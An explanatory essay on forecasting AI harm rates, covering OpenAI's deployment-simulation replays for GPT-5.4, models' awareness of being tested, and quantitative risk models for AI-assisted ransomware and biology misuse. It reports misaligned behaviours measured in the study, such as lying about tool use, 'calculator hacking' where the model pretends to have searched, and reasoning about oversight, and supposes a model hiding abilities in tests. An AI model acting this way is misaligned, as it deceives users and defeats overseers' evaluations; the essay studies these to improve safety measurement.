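Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. To forecast the harm rates of GPT-5.4, they randomly sampled user messages from conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, deleted everything after each one, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. AI graders labelled the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share labelled as harmful was the forecast. After the release, the same graders labelled GPT-5.4's replies to real users.

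Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment and encouraging emotional dependence on the model. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only in retrospect.

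Unlike a fixed set of test prompts, the replays use real requests in realistic proportions. But the new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model. If users would ask different things in response to the new model, the replays won't show it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

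Using the same graders before and after release makes the forecast rate comparable with the rate in deployed use, but the forecast can then look accurate even if the graders miss much of the harm both times.

### The preregistration and its amendments

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and the scoring rules in advance. They predicted that the simulation would beat two simpler methods. The first uses the previous model's harm rates as the forecast. The second tests the new model on "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had previously led models to misbehave. It then estimates real rates from the test results, using the relation between the two in three earlier models.

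For a forecast rate $p$ and $K$ harmful replies among $N$ real ones, the score is

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right].$$

A lower score is better. To compare two methods, the researchers averaged the difference in score across categories. They then computed a p-value, the probability of an average difference at least as favourable to the simulation if the sign of each category's difference were random.

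The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The team then found two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had made the challenging-prompts forecasts too weak. The other was a typing error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, entered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

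| Version of the forecasts | Beat the previous rate | p-value | Beat challenging prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions simply as "pre-registered", but only those in the first row were made before release, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. The paper itself reports every version and warns against treating the last p-value as confirmation.

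### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 pairs of category and model, the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This high correlation mostly reflects the wide differences between categories. Fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremism, and any sensible forecast will get that difference roughly right. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

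In the corrected results, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates. Three categories largely determine this result, because the score gives most weight to common misbehaviour and to large misses. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, where the rate rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 and the forecast was 198. It did much worse on fabricated facts and on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Its gains and losses in the other 17 categories almost cancel out.

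The simulation was more useful when rates changed a lot. Among the nine content categories with challenging prompts, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 over three launches. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them, and the challenging prompts predicted 7. Three of the six failures for challenging prompts were ties on extremism, where the tests found no unsafe replies from either model. The simulation was right about all four of the changes at the GPT-5.4 launch, but these were the only ones of the 13 whose outcomes the researchers had not already seen.

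The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% figure (12 of 13) as though it applied to all 20 categories, but the figure for all 20 is 84%. Both figures exclude the smaller changes. When those are included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 20 of 27 changes in the nine content categories, and the challenging prompts correctly predicted 16.

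The simulation was a more accurate forecast than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer has to decide which rates matter before release, when it can't yet know which ones will change this much.

### Replay error and traffic change

A forecast can be wrong because the replays differ from real use, or because users bring different requests to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 also replay its own traffic after release. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for its harm rate when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its rate when it replays its own, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. Then

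$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the error from changed traffic. The second is the replay error, since the model and the conversations are the same and only the technical setting differs. The two errors can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both are small.

Replay error caused most of the largest misses. With perfect replays, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The worst actual miss was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 but occurred at 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used for the replays and the software that serves real users, which they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be better,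 but this explanation came after the fact and needs another launch to confirm it.

Forecast errors caused by changes in traffic may be harder to remove. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, because harm rates drift within the life of a single model. That wouldn't help when a new feature changes what people use the model for.

### A harassment threshold

The harassment forecast shows how these errors affect an exceedance probability. The calculation here is new, based on the published figures and an assumed harm threshold of 50 per 100,000 replies (the 5 in 10,000 used earlier). The simulation gave a rate of 36.5 per 100,000. The paper doesn't state how many replays produced that forecast, but it lists about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. With 200,000 replays, the forecast would correspond to about 73 harmful replies.

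If sampling error were the only uncertainty, the posterior under the Jeffreys prior would put 0.2% of its probability above 50. A developer using the earlier action cut-off of 4.8% would therefore release the model, but the real rate was 63.4.

The calculation treats the replays as a random sample of the replies that users will receive, but they come from a slightly different population. The earlier launches provide a way to estimate the size of that difference. The paper lists forecast and measured rates for the same nine content categories in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, giving 18 pairs. The error for each pair is the natural logarithm of the measured rate divided by the forecast. The root mean square of these errors is 0.66, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of nearly two.

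Part of that 0.66 is sampling error, especially for rare categories such as extremism, where a few replies determine the rate. If there are 200,000 replies on each side, subtracting the expected sampling variance leaves about 0.5. This remaining error, the forecast discrepancy, would persist however many conversations the developer replayed.

If the logarithm of the real rate $\theta$ is normally distributed around the logarithm of the forecast $\hat\theta$, with standard deviation $s$, the exceedance probability is

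$$P(\theta > \tau) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\log(\hat\theta/\tau)}{s}\right).$$

With $\hat\theta = 36.5$, $\tau = 50$ and $s = 0.66$, this gives a 32% probability of exceeding the threshold. Using 0.5 for the discrepancy and adding the small sampling error for harassment gives 27%. The probability is therefore about 30%, well over 100 times the figure from sampling error alone. The developer should restrict the model or investigate further.

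Even 30% may be too low, because past forecasts were too low on average. Measured rates were higher than forecast by a geometric mean factor of about 1.3 for GPT-5.1 and 1.4 for GPT-5.2. Multiplying the harassment forecast by the average of these factors raises it to the threshold of 50, and the probability of exceeding the threshold to 50%. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2's harassment rate of 56.0 would have given a probability of about 55%, allowing for how much rates changed at earlier launches.

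| Basis of the calculation | Probability that harassment exceeds 50 per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Simulation, sampling error only | 0.2% |
| Simulation, with forecast discrepancy | about 30% |
| Simulation, also corrected for past forecasts being too low | 50% |
| Previous model's rate, with past changes between models | about 55% |

For harassment, the simulation was less accurate than both the naive method and the challenging-prompts estimate of 47.6. An analyst could have found a warning in the two earlier launches, where measured harassment was 1.8 and 1.9 times the forecast. For GPT-5.4 it was 1.7 times the forecast. Harassment is the only one of the nine categories with such a steady error, so these results don't show that each category needs its own correction. For self-harm, the measured rate was 0.9, 3.8 and 0.7 times the forecast across the three launches. Among nine categories, one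 steady pattern could be luck, and two earlier launches are too few to tell.

Because of the discrepancy, even an unlimited number of replays would leave the exceedance probability at about 27%. For the probability to fall below the 4.8% cut-off with a typical error of 0.66, the forecast would have to be about a third of the threshold, or 17 per 100,000 here. A developer who wants to clear models with forecasts closer to the threshold has to make the replays more accurate and then show over several launches that the errors have shrunk.

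### Checking the intervals on GPT-5.4

The nine GPT-5.4 content categories were not used to estimate the 0.66, so they can be used to test it. The table gives two 90% intervals for each category. One reflects sampling error alone, and the other runs from the forecast divided by 2.96 to the forecast multiplied by 2.96, which is $e^{1.645 \times 0.66}$. All figures are per 100,000 replies, and an asterisk marks an interval that does not contain the measured rate.

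| Category | Forecast | Measured | Sampling error only | With past forecast errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 29.8–43.8* | 12–108 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 19.6–31.2* | 8.5–74 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 81–104* | 31–273 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 4.9–11.4* | 2.7–23 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.3–2.8* | 0.4–3.8* |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 11.6–20.8 | 5.4–47 |
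| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | 8.3–16.3 | 4.1–36 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 13.7 | 7.9–15.7 | 3.9–34 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 3.1–8.5 | 1.9–16 |

The narrow intervals contain four of the nine measured rates, and the wide ones contain eight. The extremism forecast is based on two or three replies. That category is a borderline case because an interval that combines the 0.5 discrepancy with the category's own sampling error ends very close to the measured rate.

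Nine results are enough to reject the narrow intervals but not to confirm the wide ones. If intervals had 90% coverage and the categories were independent, the chance of four or fewer hits out of nine would be less than one in a thousand. But intervals with only 70% coverage would produce eight or nine hits about 20% of the time. The categories also aren't independent, because they share a model, a replay system and a grader, so nine categories provide less evidence than nine separate launches would.

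The wide intervals also cover 9 of the other 11 GPT-5.4 categories, although the 0.66 comes only from disallowed content. That makes 17 of 20 overall, close to the nominal 90%. The real rate was above the interval in the other three categories, which were extremism, emotional reliance (only just) and calculator hacking.

The forecast for calculator hacking was much further off than the others, with a logarithmic error of 3.0, or 4.6 times the typical error. If errors followed a normal distribution, the observed rate would be that far above the forecast about once in 450,000 forecasts, but here it happened once in 20. A distribution with heavier tails fits better. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, the chance is about 1%.

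The choice between a normal and a t distribution has little effect for harassment, where the exceedance probability is 32% under one and 33% under the other, but it has a large effect when the forecast is far below the threshold. For calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 and a threshold of 20, the normal distribution gives an exceedance probability of about 0.01% and the t distribution gives 1.7%. Twenty categories are too few to determine the shape of the tail, so very small exceedance probabilities based on such forecasts are unreliable.

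### Whether models recognise the replays

Models often recognise that they are being tested, but replays of real conversations might avoid this weakness of other tests. Awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, according to an OpenAI post on models' reasoning about their own situation.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2, replaying its own traffic. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether a conversation was real use or a test, and searched the model's written reasoning for two signs: statements that it was being evaluated for alignment, and any thinking about how it was being overseen, which they call metagaming. Williams and colleagues report these rates:

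| | Judged to be a test | States that it is being evaluated | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The judges mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. When they mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

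The contrast with traditional tests is so large that the exact figures hardly matter. It is less clear that replays are indistinguishable from real use. The judges labelled both kinds of conversation as real about 95% of the time, but they saw one conversation at a time, which is a weaker test than asking them to pick the replay out of a pair. Stated awareness was also less common in the replays, with about 21 cases compared with 54 in real use, in samples of around 300,000 each. A reply to the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that this gap arises because tool errors and other unexpected events make models suspicious.

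These rates may not hold for newer models. Transformer, an AI news publication, describes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as "remarkably aware of being evaluated". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and that it should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. A more perceptive model could detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed, such as a tool that returns a stale result, so developers would need to repeat the measurements for each new model.

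### New kinds of misbehaviour

Forecasts for 20 categories don't cover harms outside them, so the researchers also ran an automated search for new types of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. They found none, and concluded that any new type would have occurred in less than 0.00286% of replies, the detection limit described earlier.

That limit assumes that the search catches every type appearing at least ten times in the sample, and there is little evidence that it does. The researchers' search of simulated GPT-5.1 traffic would have revealed calculator hacking before release, but that was a single, fairly common behaviour they already knew about. If the search had only an 80% chance of noticing a type that appeared ten times, it would miss a new type at the limit about one time in five, instead of the one time in 200 that sampling alone implies.

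The conclusion also assumes that the sampled replies are independent. It covers only the study's filtered ChatGPT conversations, which include no coding-agent sessions. A known misbehaviour that becomes much worse would not count as new.

The detection limit is higher before release. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.01% for 200,000 replays, compared with 700,000 real replies after release. The replays could therefore miss a new misbehaviour that affects 1 reply in 20,000, and it would appear only in the search after release. The sampling methods for rare events are more suitable for harms much rarer than that. OpenAI says that deployment simulation can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

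Users' reactions can also provide evidence after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI models can use these reactions to find unknown failures. This gives developers evidence beyond the model's replies, but the method would presumably miss failures that users don't notice or don't mind.

### Agents and tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model make those calls on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

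The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, the misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. This is encouraging, since replay error caused the worst misses in the chat study. But the test used a model already in use. A new model may take a different path from the old one, and the original tool results are then less useful for forecasting its behaviour.

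OpenAI has continued to use the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 traffic to estimate rates of disallowed content. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many high-severity warnings for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison of either set of estimates with rates measured after release. A comparison for GPT-5.5 could show whether the repaired replay software has reduced the errors.

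### Forecasts without private data

No other developer or outside group seems to have published a similar comparison of forecast harm rates with rates in real use. Outsiders lack both the conversations to replay and the real rates to check forecasts against. OpenAI's researchers tested a partial substitute, WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats.

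Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates in 19 categories, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

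For a threshold decision, the factor of 11 is the more useful figure. If the logarithmic errors are roughly normal and centred on zero, that factor implies a standard deviation of about 1.2, nearly twice the 0.66 from private data. A WildChat forecast of 36.5 would then give a 40% probability of exceeding a threshold of 50. To get a probability below the 4.8% cut-off, an outside auditor would need a forecast of about an eighth of the threshold. An auditor with only public data can therefore clear a model that is far below the threshold or flag one that is far above it, but can't decide cases in between.

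Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors for six categories linked to agents and tools, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background, were about 37 times those for the other categories. WildChat predates most uses of agents and tools, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect some kinds of deception. Withholding it raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

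Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that generates artificial conversations. The two tests' rankings of these models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. It is unknown whether either test predicts harm rates among the other companies' users, because those companies haven't published measured rates. Until they do, an analyst who uses the 0.66 for another developer's model is assuming that forecasts for that model would be about as accurate as OpenAI's.

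## Trials, expert judgement and risk models for severe harms

To estimate how often an AI model contributes to a large biological or cyber attack, analysts divide the path to the harm into steps, estimate each step from records, trials or expert judgement, and combine the estimates into a distribution for the total harm. They can't make this estimate by sampling the model's replies, because such an attack depends on what people do with the replies over weeks or months, and there are few or no past cases to count. Analysts can calculate an exceedance probability from the combined distribution as from any other, but it depends much more on judgement than one based on counts.

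### How a risk model is built

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method they developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. For a misuse scenario, the expected harm per year is

$$H = N \times A \times p \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of groups that attempt the attack, $A$ is the number of attempts per group per year, $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attempt.

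The success probability $p$ is usually the hardest factor to estimate as a whole, so the analysts break it into steps. If an attack needs every step to succeed, $p$ is the product of the steps' probabilities, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If an attacker can try two independent routes, the probability that at least one works is $p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2$. For example, if the routes have a 30% and a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 44%.

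Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where the attack is most likely to fail. But experts who estimate each step separately may have different attacks in mind, so their combined estimates may not describe any real attack.

The analysts first estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on a capability test. They give each factor a distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from each distribution, multiplies the values to get a total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of totals above the harm threshold is the exceedance probability.

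### A ransomware scenario

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. In one, criminal groups of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through software the firm has not updated, copy its data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom.

The baseline has 10 such groups, each making 200 attacks a year. An attack has to get through nine steps, with probabilities from 50% to about 90%, and their product is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The expected harm is therefore

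$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}.$$

The table compares some of the baseline values with the ranges for attackers with full access to the best AI capabilities of late 2025. These ranges are based on estimates from AI models playing the part of experts.

| Factor | Baseline best estimate | With AI, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4–58 |
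| Getting into the network | 60% | 18–93% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 10–92% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 18–95% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 45–86% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% | 69–93% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65 million | $0.28–1.8 million |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 12–63% |

A rough calculation from the published ranges treats the factors as independent and holds the number of attacks per group at 200. It gives an expected harm of about $10 million to $1 billion a year (5th to 95th percentile), with a median of about $120 million. The probability of exceeding a harm threshold is about 14% at $500 million a year and 5% at $1 billion. Including uncertainty about the number of attacks would widen the range.

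No single factor explains this hundredfold range. Even if analysts knew the exact number of groups, the range would still be about fortyfold. Murray and colleagues likewise found that fixing any one factor left much of the uncertainty in their totals.

The calculation also shows why analysts run simulations instead of multiplying the most probable value of each factor. Multiplying those values gives about $240 million, twice the median. For several steps the most probable value is near the top of the range, so multiplying them amounts to assuming that nearly everything goes well for the attacker.

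The baseline is uncertain too. The ransom figure is an average of $165,000 per successful attack, counting victims who pay nothing. US victims of LockBit ransomware paid $91 million over about 1,700 attacks between 2020 and 2023, or about $53,000 per attack. The higher figure relies partly on a survey that asked firms about their most significant attack, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge may bias it upwards.

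*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities when historical data are scarce. Bands avoid implying more precision than the evidence supports, but they may be too wide to settle a decision. A developer with an action cut-off of 4.8%, as in the earlier example, can't tell from a band of 1% to 10% whether to release the model.

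### Expected harm and actual harm

The distribution in this scenario describes uncertainty about the expected annual harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year. The difference matters most for rare disasters. If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $100 billion in harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If analysts knew these figures exactly, the probability that the expected harm exceeds $1 billion would be zero, but the actual harm would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding $1 billion in any given year.

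A developer therefore has to state which of the two the harm threshold applies to. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme events cause much of the damage, and recommend modelling those events separately.

The cyber estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous capabilities and that defenders do not respond. A developer deciding whether to release a model with safeguards would need to account for the probability that attackers get past them. Murray and colleagues left this probability out because determined attackers could still jailbreak even the newest models and reach most of their capabilities.

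### Adding a controlled trial

A controlled trial can replace part of the expert judgement in such a risk model. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare their success rates. The ratio of the two rates is called the uplift.

In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory biology tasks, 77 with help from AI models available in mid-2025 and 76 without. Four of those with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%).

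The uplift is very uncertain because the counts are so small. With Jeffreys priors on both completion rates, the 95% credible interval for their ratio runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, and the probability that AI at least doubled the rate is about 7%. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% at the usual 5% significance level.

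Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to the individual tasks, which estimated an uplift of 1.4 times per task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that posterior is roughly log-normal, its standard deviation on the natural logarithmic scale is 0.32, and the formula used for the harassment forecast gives a probability of about 13% that the uplift is above 2 and about 15% that AI made people less successful. The per-task estimate uses more of the data than the completion rate does, but it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis because the researchers chose the model after seeing the results.

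To use the trial in a risk model, the analyst multiplies each simulated success probability by an uplift drawn from this posterior, as long as the result stays below 100%. If the expected harm without AI has a median of one fifth of the harm threshold and is about as uncertain as in the ransomware scenario, the exceedance probability is about 12%. Applying the trial's estimated uplift of 1.4, with its uncertainty, raises this to 19%. If the uplift were known to be exactly 1.4, the probability would be 18%, so a larger trial that confirmed the estimate would barely change the result.

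How the analyst applies the uplift makes more difference. If the same uncertain uplift applies to each of three successive tasks, the median increase is $1.4^3$, or about 2.7 times, and the exceedance probability rises to 36%. But participants with AI were no more likely to complete the core sequence, so the trial gives little support for multiplying the uplift across tasks. The trial also can't show how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do.

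Trials date quickly because they test particular AI models. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have been published, so an analyst assessing a newer model has to guess how much the uplift has grown. A realistic trial is impossible for some attackers, and Murray and colleagues give the example of state intelligence services attacking espionage targets.

### Asking experts

When there is no suitable trial, analysts ask experts. The SaferAI researchers describe an imagined AI model by the hardest test task it can solve more than nine times out of ten, then ask experts to estimate what one factor would be if attackers had that model. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest problems, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

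For each question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence by letting experts choose their own confidence level instead of asking for an interval at a fixed level, such as 90%. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group and then answer again. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five capability levels, so each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part.

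The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about probabilities. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart the answers can be. The disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave the same estimate at every capability level, and another gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline.

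The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were further from the group's average gave wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Some experts may therefore have been too sure of unusual views, although the group's average could itself be wrong.

Reviewers also checked the baseline estimates. In one test that Murray and colleagues describe, the researchers secretly changed three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and a reviewer objected to all three. This suggests he was reading critically, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

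### Combining and weighting the answers

The SaferAI simulation picks one expert at random for each draw and samples every factor from that expert's distributions. This preserves any expert's tendency to give high values across all factors. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the combined exceedance probability is the average of the experts' individual exceedance probabilities.

Suppose eight experts each put the probability of exceeding a threshold at 1%, and a ninth puts it at 60%. The average is 7.6%, which is above the 4.8% cut-off, so a developer using the average would restrict the model because of one expert. The median is 1%, so a developer using the median would release it. Neither rule is always better, since the ninth expert may know something the others don't or may have misunderstood the question.

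Weighting experts by past accuracy is one way to resolve this. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts also answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst already knows. An expert gets more weight for narrow intervals and for intervals that contain the known answers about as often as stated. If an expert's 90% intervals contain only five of ten known answers, the expert gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 times. If the ninth expert above had a third of the weight of each of the others, the combined probability would fall to 3.4%, and the developer would release the model.

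Good test questions about AI misuse are hard to find. An expert may know last year's ransom payments well but have no special ability to judge what a more capable AI model would let criminals do. Weighting experts equally avoids relying on a doubtful measure of skill, but it gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one.

### AI models in place of experts

Answering all the questions for one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the SaferAI researchers used only Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, for the other eight scenarios. They instructed it to answer as five different security specialists. They also ran it on the small-firm ransomware scenario to compare its answers with those of the human experts.

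The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than theirs. Because the factors multiply, the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the AI's. If every total in the rough ransomware calculation were three times as high, the probability of exceeding $500 million would rise from 14% to about 40%.

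The simulated specialists also agreed with each other more than the people did. All five are the same model given different descriptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people would be. An earlier check found that the AI's estimates followed those of one of two groups of human experts. Another found that its uplift estimates from two benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The second check tested only consistency, so it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

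Estimated harm even fell in two scenarios when attackers gained access to AI, partly because the AI estimator predicted that the tools might mislead attackers, and partly because it gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline ranges. The researchers describe quantities with a PERT distribution, whose mean is $(a+4m+b)/6$ for a minimum $a$, most probable value $m$ and maximum $b$. For example, a baseline range from 1 to 12 with a most probable value of 2 has a mean of 3.5. If the AI estimator raises the most probable value to 2.2 but gives a range from 1.5 to 3, the mean falls to about 2.2. Estimated harm can therefore fall simply because the AI estimator left out the worst cases.

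Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The AI's narrow ranges are a particular problem for estimating an exceedance probability, which depends on the upper tail.

### Confidence in a safety case

Developers can also present the evidence on severe harms as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ask how confident one can be in the conclusion of such an argument. Their example is part of an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to help cyber attackers. This part has seven components, all of which must hold.

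They calculate the overall confidence in two ways. One multiplies the confidence in each component, assuming the components are independent. The other adds up the doubt about each component and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower bound even if the components are related. Either way, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, the overall confidence is 70% by multiplication and 65% by adding doubts.

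Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify 99.3% confidence in claims about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. This is a serious objection to giving a single number for the whole argument, because that number will be low unless its inputs are implausibly high, and the inputs are themselves judgements.

One reply is that an argument can combine separate lines of evidence for the same claim. If two lines are independent and each supports the claim with 90% confidence, the chance that both fail is only 1%. But two lines of evidence about an AI model often share a weakness. If both rely on tests, and there is a 5% chance that the model hid its abilities in all the tests, that possibility alone leaves a 5% chance that both lines fail.

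Barrett and colleagues also argue that putting numbers on doubts helps a developer find the weakest parts of an argument and decide which to fix first, even if the total isn't credible. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but not a good reason to base a release decision on the total.

A third option is for a developer to argue that the probability of harm above a stated level is at most some figure, rather than that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Murray and colleagues accept that the problem of high confidence partly applies to their own method, but think that distributions and simulation still allow confident conclusions. This is possible if the claim is modest enough. For example, the rough ransomware calculation gives 95% confidence that the expected harm is below $1 billion a year, but only 86% that it is below $500 million.

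Even then, the argument behind the figure may be wrong. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster whose sunshine forecasts are wrong one time in 20. Suppose a risk model gives an exceedance probability of 3%, the developer is 90% confident that the risk model is sound, and the probability would be 30% if it were unsound. The overall probability is then $0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 5.7\%$, which is above the 4.8% cut-off even though the risk model's 3% is below it.

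### Unsolved problems

There is no agreed standard for any of this. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they group the open questions under five headings:

- **Structure:** what data to use, how to connect the steps of a model, and how to use several models together.
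- **Scope:** how much of the range of possible harms the models should cover, and in how much detail.
- **Evidence:** how to question experts and combine their answers with other evidence.
- **Validation:** how to measure a model's quality, keep track of its assumptions and update it.
- **Governance:** who should build, check and oversee the models.

Some of these questions need more data, but others involve disagreements about concepts or a lack of suitable institutions. The cyber work, for example, covers only part of the total risk that a regulator might want to limit, because the researchers had to narrow each of their nine scenarios to make it specific enough to estimate. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation, tiered disclosure, and institutions that can maintain risk models over time.

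### The lack of outcomes to check against

Nobody can yet check these distributions against outcomes, because there is no record of how much damage criminals cause with an AI model of a given ability. The 14% probability of exceeding $500 million is therefore a summary of judgements with unknown calibration. A forecast of harassment rates, by contrast, can be compared with millions of real replies within weeks.

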